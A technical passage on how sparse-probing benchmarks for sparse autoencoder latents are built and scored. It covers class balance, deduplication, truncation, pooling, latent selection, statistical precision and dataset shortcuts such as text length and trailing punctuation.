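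The table shows why this matters for comparing scores, using a single probe that correctly identifies 90% of sports items and mislabels 10% of the others as sports.

| Share of sports items | Accuracy of always answering no | Accuracy of the probe | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The probe is equally good in all three rows, and its AUC would be the same. Its F1 falls by almost half because the false alarms increasingly outnumber the real sports items. An F1 of 0.82 on AG News and an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced film-review task may therefore reflect the same ability. The cross-entropy that Gao and colleagues report also depends on the share of positives. A probe that ignores the text and always predicts that share as its probability has a loss of 0.69 when the classes are balanced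 and 0.56 when 25% of texts are positive.

Balanced classes make tasks comparable and make the best use of a limited number of test texts. Natural frequencies are more realistic for deploying a probe, for instance to find the one message in a thousand that is a threat. At that frequency, the probe in the table would raise about 111 false alarms for each threat it caught. However, the frequencies in a public corpus often depend on how somebody compiled it. A quarter of AG News may be about sports for this reason, so that figure is little evidence of the share of sports in any newspaper. Kantamneni and colleagues study imbalance in a separate experiment. They vary the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in the training and test sets.

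*SAEBench* divides each dataset into subsets of up to five classes so that at least 20% of the texts are positive. If one task included all 25 professions, the average profession would make up only 4% of the texts. The choice of subset also determines the negatives, and picking out nurses is harder when the other four professions are medical than when they include painters and lawyers. *SAEBench* doesn't state whether the texts sampled for each task keep the 20% share. Most tasks seem to be closer to balance, because probes on single coordinates of the residual stream have an average accuracy of 0.65 on one of the models, whereas always answering no would score 0.80 with 20% positives.

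### Turning questions into yes-or-no tasks

A probe can classify AG News items as written, but a question-answering dataset needs rewording because a question on its own is neither true nor false. Kantamneni and colleagues put each question after "Q:" and a candidate answer after "A:", then label the pair by whether the answer is correct. Multiple-choice datasets are convenient for this because they already include plausible wrong answers.

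The template changes what information can solve the task. One could apply it to AG News by adding a candidate topic to each item, for example "Topic: sports", and asking whether it is correct. Suppose half of the items are about sports and half about business, and each gets the right topic half of the time. A latent for sports news then fires on as many correct pairs as incorrect ones, so its AUC is 0.5, and so is that of a latent for the added word "sports". Solving the task requires comparing the item's topic with the candidate topic. On the original task of identifying sports news, the sports-news latent alone would be nearly perfect. Two tasks built from the same news items can therefore measure quite different things, and a suite that includes both averages over them.

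Wrong answers taken at random from other questions will often be obviously off topic, so a probe can succeed by detecting that mismatch. If the right answers are longer or more precise than the wrong ones, the probe may be able to tell them apart without using the question. One safeguard is to use each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so that the question's wording can't predict the label. Both copies must then go into the same part of the train-test split.

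### Removing duplicates

Newspapers reprint agency reports, and people repost tweets. If one copy of a text ends up in the training part and another in the test part, the probe can get the second right by having memorized the first. Suppose a probe classifies 85% of new texts correctly, and 10% of the test texts are copies of training texts, all of which it gets right. Its measured accuracy is then

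$$0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.865.$$

The gain from duplicates is small, but differences between methods are often no larger. Duplicates also tend to raise the scores of dense probes more, because a dense probe with thousands of weights can memorize far more than a probe with one weight. The description of the sparse-probing data in *SAEBench* covers the sampling, the cutting and the choice of classes, but includes no step for removing duplicates.

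Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts. Near-copies, such as two versions of the same agency report, are harder to find, and repeated names are harder still, because the passages around them differ. Gurnee and colleagues allowed each name at most three times in each of their datasets about people, so that they would not mistake a neuron that responds to one famous politician for one that responds to politicians in general. A stricter rule would put all passages about one person on the same side of the split.

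### Deciding which part of the text to keep

Long texts take more compute, and models accept only a limited number of tokens, so suites set a maximum length. *SAEBench* uses a limit of 128 tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues allow 1,024 and cut longer texts from the left, while Gao and colleagues used a context of 64 tokens in all their experiments. These limits leave a 60-token news item whole but remove nearly all of a court opinion.

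Cutting from the left suits a probe that uses the last token, because that token's activation can draw on everything before it. It is also safer for question-and-answer prompts, because cutting from the right would remove the candidate answer first and leave a label that refers to nothing. But news articles usually put the most important facts first, so cutting a long one from the left removes the most informative part. In their datasets about people, Gurnee and colleagues cut each passage to end with the person's name and include up to 128 tokens.

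The start of a text can also reveal the answer. Gurnee and colleagues took an excerpt from a random position in each parliamentary document, partly because the opening may reveal which country the speaker comes from. Source files often open with a licence notice or other standard text, which is in English whatever the programming language, so they left out the first 50 tokens when averaging the activations. SAEBench instead drops the first 150 characters, which is about the same length, and calls this a crude attempt. Many licence notices are much longer than that. When probing for facts about people, Gurnee and colleagues used only the activations on the surname, because first names often reveal a person's gender.

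Even with these precautions, the parliamentary texts are all similar in style and subject. Gurnee and colleagues note that their probes may have picked up a style or a topic rather than the language itself. Other unintended cues become apparent only when someone inspects a finished task.

### Splitting into training and test parts

*SAEBench* has four training texts for every test text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues use test sets that average 1,945 texts, more than their average training set. When a dataset has only 1,200 labelled texts, using more of them to train a better probe leaves fewer to measure it accurately. A small training set favours sparse probes, because a probe that uses one latent needs few training examples, while a dense probe may need thousands.

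Many probes also have settings that the researcher must choose, such as how strongly to penalize large weights. Choosing them by the test score would inflate that score, so researchers need a third set of texts, the validation set. Kantamneni and colleagues take it from the training texts. With more than 128 training texts, they set aside 20%. With 13 to 128, they divide the texts into six groups and use each group in turn for validation. With 4 to 12, they hold out two texts at a time, and with three or fewer, they have to use the training score.

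The test set can still influence decisions in less obvious ways. Kantamneni and colleagues used average test scores in the standard setting to choose the SAEs and values of $k$ for the rest of the study, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. The leak is probably harmless, because they followed trends across many datasets and it favours SAEs, which did badly anyway. Choosing the best SAE for each task by its test score would have been a serious error.

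A random split also makes the test texts resemble the training texts, so the test shows whether a probe works on other AG News texts. Testing on deliberately different texts is a separate experiment.

### How precise a score is

A test set is a sample, so another sample of the same size would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test texts, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

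$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 0.85 with 1,000 test texts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 1000} \approx 0.011$. With 100 test texts it is 0.036. Halving the standard error requires four times as many texts. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.83 to 0.87 with 1,000 texts and from about 0.78 to 0.92 with 100.

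The precision of an AUC estimate depends mostly on the number of test texts in the rarer class. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04 with 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, but about 0.11 with 5 positives and 95 negatives. This is the other reason to balance a test set. It also makes results at the extremes of an imbalance experiment much noisier than those in the middle, unless the test sets are large.

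Comparing two probes is easier than these numbers suggest, because both take the same test. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, the first probe alone is right on 35 and the second alone on 25. On the other 940, they are both right or both wrong. The first probe leads by 0.010. If each probe had its own test set, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.016. On a shared test set only the 60 disagreements matter, and the standard error is

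$$\frac{\sqrt{35 + 25 - (35-25)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.008.$$

This is half as large, but still too large to call the first probe better. Readers can't do this calculation from the two accuracies alone, which is a good reason to also release the answers for individual texts.

### Many small tasks or a few large ones

For a fixed number of labelled texts, many small tasks give a better estimate of how a method performs across tasks in general than a few large ones. Suppose there is money for 10,000 labelled test texts, enough for 10 tasks with 1,000 texts each or 100 tasks with 100 each. If accuracies are around 0.85, sampling error contributes about 0.004 to the error of the average in both cases. But tasks also differ in difficulty. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, the choice of tasks adds an error of $0.10/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.032$ with 10 tasks and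 0.010 with 100.

Small tasks are worse for finding out what happens on a particular task. With 100 test texts, most differences between good probes could be due to chance, so a claim such as "this method wins on medical texts" needs larger test sets. Counts of wins have the same weakness, because chance decides many of the individual comparisons. Small tasks are also more likely to come from small, carelessly made datasets. The advantage of having 100 tasks also depends on each task providing separate evidence.

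### Why tasks from one corpus are not independent

The four AG News tasks use the same news items. If a probe mistakes an item labeled Sports for business because it covers a football club's finances, that is an error in both the sports task and the business task. Likewise, an SAE that happens to have good latents for news will do well on all four tasks, and counting this as four successes overstates the evidence.

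One can estimate how much a suite loses this way. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, let $m_s$ be the number that come from source $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between results on two tasks from the same source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If tasks from different sources are unrelated, then the average over all tasks is as precise as an average over

$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T^2}{T + \rho\left(\sum_s m_s^2 - T\right)}$$

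independent tasks. In the suite of Kantamneni and colleagues, $T$ is 113 and the sum of squares is 1,663, of which the two largest sources, with 30 and 23 tasks, contribute 1,429. The middle column below gives the result. The last column is for an average in which each of the 27 sources gets the same weight, divided equally among its tasks.

| Correlation within a source | Effective tasks, equal weight per task | Effective tasks, equal weight per source |
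|---|---|---|
| 0 | 113 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 33 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 |

Nobody seems to have published the correlation, and it will depend on which methods are compared. But even a correlation of 0.2 makes the 113 tasks equivalent to only 30 independent ones. At that value, weighting each source equally already gives the more precise of the two averages, because it stops two sources from dominating. The same formula applies to the 35 tasks in *SAEBench*, which come from five datasets. If each dataset contributes seven tasks and the correlation is 0.5, the 35 tasks are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and an error bar that treats them all as independent is half as long as it should be.

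### How to weight the average

The weighting can decide which method wins. Suppose a new method lowers the AUC by 0.02 on each of the 53 tasks from the two largest sources and raises it by 0.01 on the other 60. With equal weight per task, the average change is

$$\frac{-53 \times 0.02 + 60 \times 0.01}{113} \approx -0.004,$$

and with equal weight per source it is

$$\frac{-2 \times 0.02 + 25 \times 0.01}{27} \approx +0.008.$$

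Equal weight per source also has drawbacks. Clickbait headlines, the only task from their source, would count as much as all 21 phrases and nine facts about people combined. If that task has a small test set, its noisy score still gets a full source's weight in the average.

It is also unclear what counts as one source. GLUE is counted as one, although it is a collection of separate datasets. The 23 tasks from the paper by Gurnee and Tegmark range from headlines to historical figures and have little in common apart from who compiled them. Splitting these into separate corpora would raise their share again. The phrases and the facts about people have different labels, but they could be counted as one source because Gurnee and colleagues took the passages for both from the test set of the Pile.

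The practical solution is to report both averages and treat a result as undecided if its sign differs between them. Gao and colleagues also plotted their scores by group, with one line each for languages, two-word phrases, occupations and AG News topics, which shows when a single group largely determines the average. For the 113-task suite, the software described in *SAE Probes Benchmark* saves a separate results file for each task, so anyone can recompute the average with different weights without training new probes.

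## How do texts become activations, a probe and a score?

Suppose a positive example in a business news task is the headline "Profit warning hits airline shares", and each word is one token. The researcher runs the headline through the language model, keeps the activations at one layer and combines the five tokens' activations into a single vector. For a probe on latents, they also encode the activations with an SAE. After processing every text this way, they select $k$ units, fit a probe on the training texts and score it on the test texts. The main suites differ at almost every step.

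### Choosing the layer

A token has a different activation at each layer. The last layers are mostly devoted to predicting the next token, so researchers usually probe an earlier layer. Gao and colleagues used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, where they expected many features not yet specialized for that prediction. *SAEBench* uses layer 12 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M.

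Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on raw activations at several layers and kept the layer where the probes did best on average. This was layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The method is sensible, but it gives raw-activation probes a small advantage in the later comparison with SAE probes, whose best layer may be different.

A single layer is also a compromise between tasks. An alternative is to probe every layer and keep the best one for each task. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, running the 113 tasks on neurons and on transcoders, which are sparse networks similar to SAEs that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. However, they picked the layer with the highest test AUC, so the reported score is partly luck. If all 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, one of their models, were equally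 good and each AUC had an independent error of about 0.02, the best layer would look about 0.04 better than it is. The real inflation is probably smaller, since neighbouring layers tend to have similar errors, and it affects neurons and transcoders alike. But the scores are not comparable with those from a layer fixed in advance. For a separate experiment on two-word phrases, they chose the layer by validation AUC, which avoids the problem.

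### From many tokens to one vector

Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the activations of a text's $T$ tokens. The simplest choice is to keep only $x_T$, the last one. The mean and the maximum, which one takes separately for each coordinate $j$, are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad m_j = \max_{t}\, x_{t,j}.$$

Attention pooling learns which tokens matter. It has two vectors, $q$ for deciding how much weight a token gets and $v$ for reading the property off it, and its output for the whole text is

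$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{q \cdot x_s}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts $q$ and $v$ together.

Suppose a latent for company results has activations of 3, 4, 0, 0 and 1 on the five words of the headline. The last token gives 1, the mean gives 1.6 and the maximum gives 4. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.1 give 3.6.

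The last token can draw on the whole text, so it suits questions with a candidate answer, which a model can judge only after reading it. But the model carries forward what helps it predict the next token, which may not include the topic of an early sentence. A probe on the last token therefore can't distinguish a model that never represented something from one that represented it only at earlier tokens. For facts about a person or place, Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that neurons matter most at the last token of the name, which may not be the last token of the text.

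The mean works well for properties that are present throughout a text, such as its language, and badly for brief ones. A latent that reaches 10 on one token out of 100 and 0 on the rest has the same mean as a latent that is 0.1 on all of them. Averaging also hides what a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs both have a raised average on French text, so either can look like a neuron for French.

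The maximum picks up a single mention in a long text, but it doesn't show whether there was one mention or fifty. It also rises with length. If a latent fires by accident on 1% of tokens, the chance that it fires at least once is 5% in a five-token headline and 72% in a text of 128 tokens. The maximum makes less sense on raw residual-stream activations, because the coordinates have no special meaning and a large negative value may be as informative as a large positive one. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly there.

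Attention pooling can find the relevant token wherever it is, but it needs twice as many weights as an ordinary dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues compared pooling methods on 60 randomly chosen tasks. The table shows some of their AUCs for probes on raw activations. The last column is for a probe that reduces each token to 20 numbers and lines them up in order.

| Task | Last token | Attention pooling | All tokens in order |
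|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.612 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.872 | 0.755 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| "Living room" | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Entailment, "neither" class | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.551 |

Attention pooling helps most on hate speech, place names and happy tweets, perhaps because the revealing word can appear anywhere in the text. It doesn't help on entailment, which depends on how two sentences relate, because the model has already processed both by the last token. The probe on all tokens in order scores close to chance on entailment. One likely reason is that when a word moves by one place, its activations occupy different coordinates, so the probe has to learn to recognize it separately at each position.

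Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token in their main experiments because most probing studies do, but they note that SAEBench combines latents across tokens. Taking the maximum of each latent across tokens raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations from 2.2% to 19.6%. This comparison did not yet include attention pooling, a better method for the probes on raw activations.

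### Encoding with the SAE

To probe latents, the researcher runs the activation through the SAE's encoder, a step that isn't needed for neurons. The SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B have a function called JumpReLU in place of ReLU. It keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. The result is a vector with 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million entries, depending on the SAE, of which perhaps one or two hundred are non-zero.

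The SAE has to encode each token's activation before pooling, because the threshold makes the order matter. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2 and its values before thresholding are 3, 0 and 0 on three tokens. Encoding first leaves 3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. Averaging first gives a value of 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent appears off. An average of several tokens' activations is also unlike the activations the SAE was trained to encode.

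### Selecting k units

With the vectors in hand, the researcher must decide which units the probe may use. Write $z_{j,i}$ for the value of unit $i$ on text $j$, $P$ for the set of positive training texts and $N$ for the negative ones. The most common rule ranks units by the absolute difference between their class means,

$$s_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{j \in P} z_{j,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} z_{j,i}\,\right|,$$

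and takes the top $k$. SAEBench and Kantamneni and colleagues both do this. It needs only one pass over the data, so it is practical even with a million latents.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's value reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(z_i; y) = \sum_{a,\,y} p(a, y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a, y)}{p(a)\,p(y)},$$

where $a$ runs over ranges of the unit's value, for instance "off" and "on". Suppose the classes are balanced and a latent is on for 60% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones. Its mutual information with the label is 0.21 bits out of a possible 1. The rule does not care how strongly a unit fires, only how its values divide up the texts. But the researcher has to choose the ranges, and a neuron that is always on has zero mutual information under an off/on split, even if its strength separates the classes perfectly.

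An L1 penalty selects units as part of fitting the probe. Training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_j,\ \sigma(w \cdot z_j + b)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more weights to exactly zero. The researcher then keeps the $k$ units with the largest weights. Unlike the two ranking rules, this one considers units together. If two latents carry the same information, they both rank highly by mean difference and waste a place, whereas the L1 penalty leaves little reason to use both.

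Exact search looks for the best set $S$ of at most $k$ units directly:

$$\min_{|S| \le k}\ \min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_j,\ \sigma(w \cdot z_j + b)\big), \qquad w_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S.$$

Trying every set is even less practical for latents than for neurons, since an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 730 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues used a cutting-plane algorithm, which repeatedly raises a lower bound on the loss of any set and stops when the loss of the best set found so far matches it. This proves that the set is optimal without testing every other one, but it works only for small $k$. For larger $k$, they started with a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, refitted, and repeated with fewer neurons each time. Whichever rule selected the neurons, they then fitted a new logistic regression on them.

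Ranking units one at a time can miss a unit that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose a quantity unrelated to the label is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4 in any text. One unit equals this quantity, plus 1 if the text is positive. A second unit equals the quantity alone. The second unit has the same mean in both classes, so ranking by mean difference puts it last, and the first unit by itself has an AUC of only 0.67. But subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for every positive text and 0 for every negative one, so exact search with $k=2$ would find this pair.

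### When mean difference picks the wrong unit

Mean difference also has a simpler weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of each unit. Compare two units on a balanced task:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on positive texts | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean on negative texts | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Difference of means | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 1.00 |
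| Difference divided by average activation | 0.29 | 2.00 |

The AUC of unit A assumes that its values follow a bell curve. Unit B is 0.5 on every positive text and zero on every negative one, so it separates the classes perfectly. Unit A's values on the two classes overlap so much that it is only a little better than guessing. Yet mean difference ranks unit A above unit B because unit A's activations are larger, and a 1-sparse probe on unit A would make it look as if no unit tracks the label.

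Dividing each difference by the unit's average activation over all training texts fixes this. The averages are 3.5 for unit A and 0.25 for unit B, so the scores become $1.0/3.5 \approx 0.29$ and $0.5/0.25 = 2.0$, and unit B ranks higher.

This repair can rank rare latents too high. A latent that is on for only one text out of 1,024, a positive one, also scores 2.0, because both its difference and its average are tiny. Dividing by the standard deviation over all texts instead gives about 0.06 for this latent, 0.49 for unit A and still 2.0 for unit B. Another option is to rank only latents that are on for some minimum number of texts.

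Selecting units with an L1 penalty still favors those with large activations unless the units are rescaled first, because a unit with small activations needs a large weight to affect the prediction, and the penalty grows with the size of the weight. Exact search doesn't have this bias, but Gurnee and colleagues first used mean difference to shorten the list of neurons and save computation. If that step removes unit B, the search finds the best set only among the remaining neurons.

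### Fitting the probe and choosing its settings

Suppose the researcher has selected two latents, one for company results and one for sport, and training sets their weights to 1.2 and −0.8 and the constant to −1. If the latents have values of 2 and 0 on a business item, the sum is 1.4 and the probe assigns a probability of 0.80 to "business". The AUC depends only on how this probability ranks against those of the other test texts.

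The penalty is a setting that the researcher has to choose. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten strengths for each logistic regression, spaced so that each is about 13 times the one before, and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. Their validation scheme, described in the previous section, changes with the number of training texts, and so does the amount of work:

| Training texts | Number of splits | Texts held out in each | Fits for ten strengths |
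|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None, uses the training score | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 66 | 2 | 660 |
| 128 | 6 | 21 or 22 | 60 |
| 1,024 | 1 | About 205 | 10 |

Holding out every possible pair of texts makes full use of scarce data, but an AUC on two texts can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is undefined when both have the same label. With six positive and six negative texts, only 36 of the 66 pairs contain one of each. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that with few training texts most methods reach a perfect validation AUC, so validation hardly helps to choose between them.

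With large datasets a single split is usually enough, because 205 validation texts give a fairly stable ranking of the ten penalty strengths. But while a dataset of 128 texts uses each one once for validation, a dataset of 129 uses only about 26, so the choice of strength becomes noisier despite the extra data. Shabalin and Piotrowski also used a 20% split, and after choosing the penalty they refitted the probe on the full training set, a quarter more texts than it was fitted on during validation.

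### Three scoring protocols

The suites put these steps together differently, so their scores answer slightly different questions.

| | Gao and colleagues | *SAEBench* | Kantamneni and colleagues (sae-probes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per probe | 1 | 1, 2 or 5 | Mostly 16 or 128 |
| Selection | Fit a probe to every latent | Largest difference of means | Largest difference of means |
| Probe | Logistic regression | Linear probe | Logistic regression with an L1 penalty |
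| Score | Lowest cross-entropy of any latent | Accuracy | AUC |

Gao and colleagues can fit a probe to every latent because each probe has only two learned parameters, $w$ and $b$. They fit the probes with the Newton-Raphson method, which uses the curvature of the loss and usually needs only a few steps. Fitting every latent avoids the problem with unit A and unit B. By contrast, the SAEBench score at $k=1$ depends on the selection rule as well as the SAE, because an SAE with a perfect latent scores low if mean difference does not rank that latent first.

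Gao and colleagues also use each latent's value before the activation function sets small values to zero. Suppose this value is usually 0.9 on positive texts and 0.2 on negative ones, but is never large enough for the SAE to keep. Their probe can still separate the classes, but a probe on the latent's final activations cannot, because they are all zero. Their metric thus tests whether the SAE has learned a useful direction, which is a weaker requirement than having a latent that turns on for the concept.

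The three scores can rank different latents first. Suppose the classes are balanced and two latents, P and Q, are each either on or off. P is on for 60% of positive texts and no negative ones, while Q is on for 90% of positive texts and 25% of negative ones.

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.46 |

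Latent Q scores better on accuracy and AUC because it misses fewer positive texts, while latent P scores better on cross-entropy because the probe can assign a probability close to 1 whenever P is on. So an SAE with precise but narrow latents will tend to score better under the protocol of Gao and colleagues, and one with broader latents under the other two.

### What k = 1, 16 and 128 measure

SAEBench focuses on $k=1$, which tests single latents, because an SAE is easiest to interpret when one latent stands for one concept. An SAE can score low on this test and still represent the concept across several latents. For example, if three latents each fire on a different third of the business items and on nothing else, each alone has an AUC of 0.67, but the three together have an AUC of 1.0.

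Kantamneni and colleagues chose $k=16$ for probes that a person can still inspect and that may overfit less, and $k=128$ for the best performance. With 128 latents, a good score shows that the SAE has kept the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. It shows very little about any single latent. Suppose an SAE has no good latent for the concept but many weak ones, each with an AUC of 0.57 and with independent errors. The best weighted sum of 16 of them has an AUC of 0.76, and the best sum of 128 has 0.98. (This assumes bell-shaped values. A real probe would do a little worse, because it has to learn the weights from limited data.)

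The L1 penalty can set some of the selected latents' weights to zero, so $k$ is an upper limit on the number of latents a probe uses. A probe with $k=128$ may use far fewer than 128.

Scores rise with $k$ in practice. For transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski report an average AUC of 0.849 with one latent, 0.888 with four and 0.907 with 16. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used the same 113 tasks with much smaller language models. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the average rose from 0.72 with one latent to 0.80 with five, and it barely changed when they retrained the SAE with other random seeds.

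Kantamneni and colleagues plotted the AUC on each task for values of $k$ up to 512. On most tasks, the AUC rises fairly smoothly, as one would expect if each extra latent adds a little evidence. On some, it jumps at a particular $k$. The jump might mean that the concept needs exactly that many latents, or it might come from the selection rule. If the one good latent has small activations and ranks 30th by mean difference, it only enters the probe at $k=32$. Comparing these results with those from a rule that adjusts for scale would show which explanation is right.

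### Picking the best latent on the data used for scoring

As the six-text example in the first section showed, some of many useless units will fit the labels by luck. If the researcher picks the latent that does best on certain texts and then reports its score on the same texts, the score is too high. The size of this bias is easy to estimate for latents that have nothing to do with the label. On $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative texts, the AUC of such a latent varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

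$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}.$$

With 50 texts in each class, the standard deviation of a useless latent's AUC is 0.058. Among 16,384 independent useless latents, the most extreme AUC will be about four standard deviations above or below 0.5, and a negative weight turns a very low AUC into a very high one. The table gives the expected AUC of the best useless latent.

| Number of latents | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
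|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 16,384 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| About 1 million | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Real latents often fire together, so there are effectively fewer candidates and the bias is somewhat smaller. The bias also matters much less when the SAE has a latent that tracks the label. With 1,000 texts, a latent with a true AUC of 0.95 will outscore any that do well by chance, and its measured score will be nearly right. The bias mostly raises scores on tasks for which the SAE has no useful latent, so the SAE looks better on these tasks than it is. It also favours wider SAEs, because they have more latents to choose from.

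The remedy is to select latents on the training texts and score them on the test texts, as Kantamneni and colleagues do within each task. Chance can then lower the score instead of raising it. With five training texts per class, about 130 of 16,384 useless latents would separate the classes perfectly by chance if their values never tied. A rule that picks one of them gets a test AUC near 0.5, even if the SAE has a good latent. So with few training texts, a low test score may mean only that the selection rule missed a good latent.

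Gao and colleagues choose the latent with the lowest cross-entropy and use that same cross-entropy as the score. On a balanced task with 1,000 texts, the best of 16,384 useless latents would by chance lower the cross-entropy from 0.693, the value for guessing, to about 0.685. The best of 16 million, the width of their largest SAE, would lower it to about 0.678. The difference is small, but researchers comparing SAEs of different widths should rule it out by using separate texts for the final score. Chance can't explain all of their results, because their metric also improved while an SAE was training, when the number of latents stays the same.

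## When is a high score not evidence of the concept?

A probe can score well on new texts because the dataset contains a shortcut, a feature such as text length that predicts the label without being the concept. Testing on separate texts from the same dataset doesn't reveal this. Repeating the experiment doesn't either, because a metric can give nearly the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

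Kantamneni and colleagues found several such faults in their own suite of 113 tasks. For each task, they took the 128 latents with the largest difference of means, trained a probe on each one alone, and had GPT-4o describe the best-performing latent. Some descriptions had nothing to do with the task. The researchers published only some of these cases and examined only two datasets in detail, so there may be more faults.

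### Text length in the AG News tasks

The same latent scored highest on all three AG News tasks, with AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991. Its description mentions mathematical and programming notation, which doesn't help identify news topics. Kantamneni and colleagues classify it as responding to context length, the number of tokens in the text. The latent also has an AUC of 1.000 on a task that, judging by its name, tests whether a moral scenario is short. Their probes read the last token, whose position is the length of the text, so any latent that varies with position can be used to infer the length.

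One latent solves all three tasks, which is odd because a probe on one latent can only rank texts from low to high activation. To get an AUC near 1, the positive topic has to be at one end of that ranking. Only two of the three positive topics can be at the ends. The third has to fall between them, and its AUC can't exceed 0.67 if its negatives come equally from the other three topics. So natural differences in length between news topics can't explain these scores. More likely, the positive and negative texts were prepared differently, for example cut differently.

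Kantamneni and colleagues didn't test whether probes on raw activations use length too. These probes have an AUC of 1.000 on the two AG News tasks for which the paper lists their scores. Scores this high are suspicious because some news items fit more than one topic. The fake-news results are suspicious too, because even the probe that lines up all tokens in order, usually one of the weakest, scores 1.000. These probes are very unlikely to be able to check the facts in an article. The real and fake articles probably come from outlets with different styles.

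A builder can prevent the length shortcut by pairing each positive text with a negative one of about the same length. Setting a maximum length is not enough, because texts below the maximum still differ in length. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on a new type of SAE, limits texts to 128 tokens, as SAEBench does. All texts over the limit end up the same length, but a 30-token news item is still shorter than a 60-token one.

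### Full stops in AI-written text

One task is to distinguish text written by ChatGPT-3.5 from text written by people. The best latent has an AUC of 0.82, which a latent that was simply on or off would get if, for example, it were on for 82% of the AI texts and 18% of the human ones. Its description mentions statistical data and measurements, but it fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of every text and found that AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and human text was more likely to end in a space.

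A plain logistic regression on raw activations revealed the same fault. The researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens from the Pile and found that most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation. Listing top tokens this way shows only the strongest pattern, whereas a probe on latents gives a list of separate patterns to inspect. The plain probe has an AUC of 0.975 on the task, so it must be using more than the full stop. The rest of its signal could come from writing style or another shortcut.

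Removing spaces and punctuation from the end of every text would eliminate this cue. Builders who generate the AI text themselves can also make it more similar to the human text. For *Who Wrote This?* (2025), a study of AI-written news in Hausa, researchers gave a Gemini model the headline of each human article and had it write an article of about the same length. That largely removes topic and length as cues, but punctuation could still differ.

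### Grammar labels in CoLA

CoLA is a collection of sentences, many of them examples from linguistics articles, labeled by whether they are acceptable English. A latent that fires on ungrammatical text has an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this latent also fires on some sentences that CoLA labels acceptable, including "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco". They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of CoLA's labels. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) describes the original check, in which five linguistics PhD students judged 200 sentences and their majority vote contradicted 13% of the labels.

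Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% intervals are about 22% to 28% and 8% to 18%. But the models' vote is not a reliable test of grammaticality. It labeled "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did" ungrammatical, although this is a normal, slightly literary construction. Models may also label a sentence ungrammatical because it lacks a full stop or has an absurd meaning, which linguists would ignore. The 13% figure is probably closer to the true error rate, though it still includes sentences on which competent speakers disagree.

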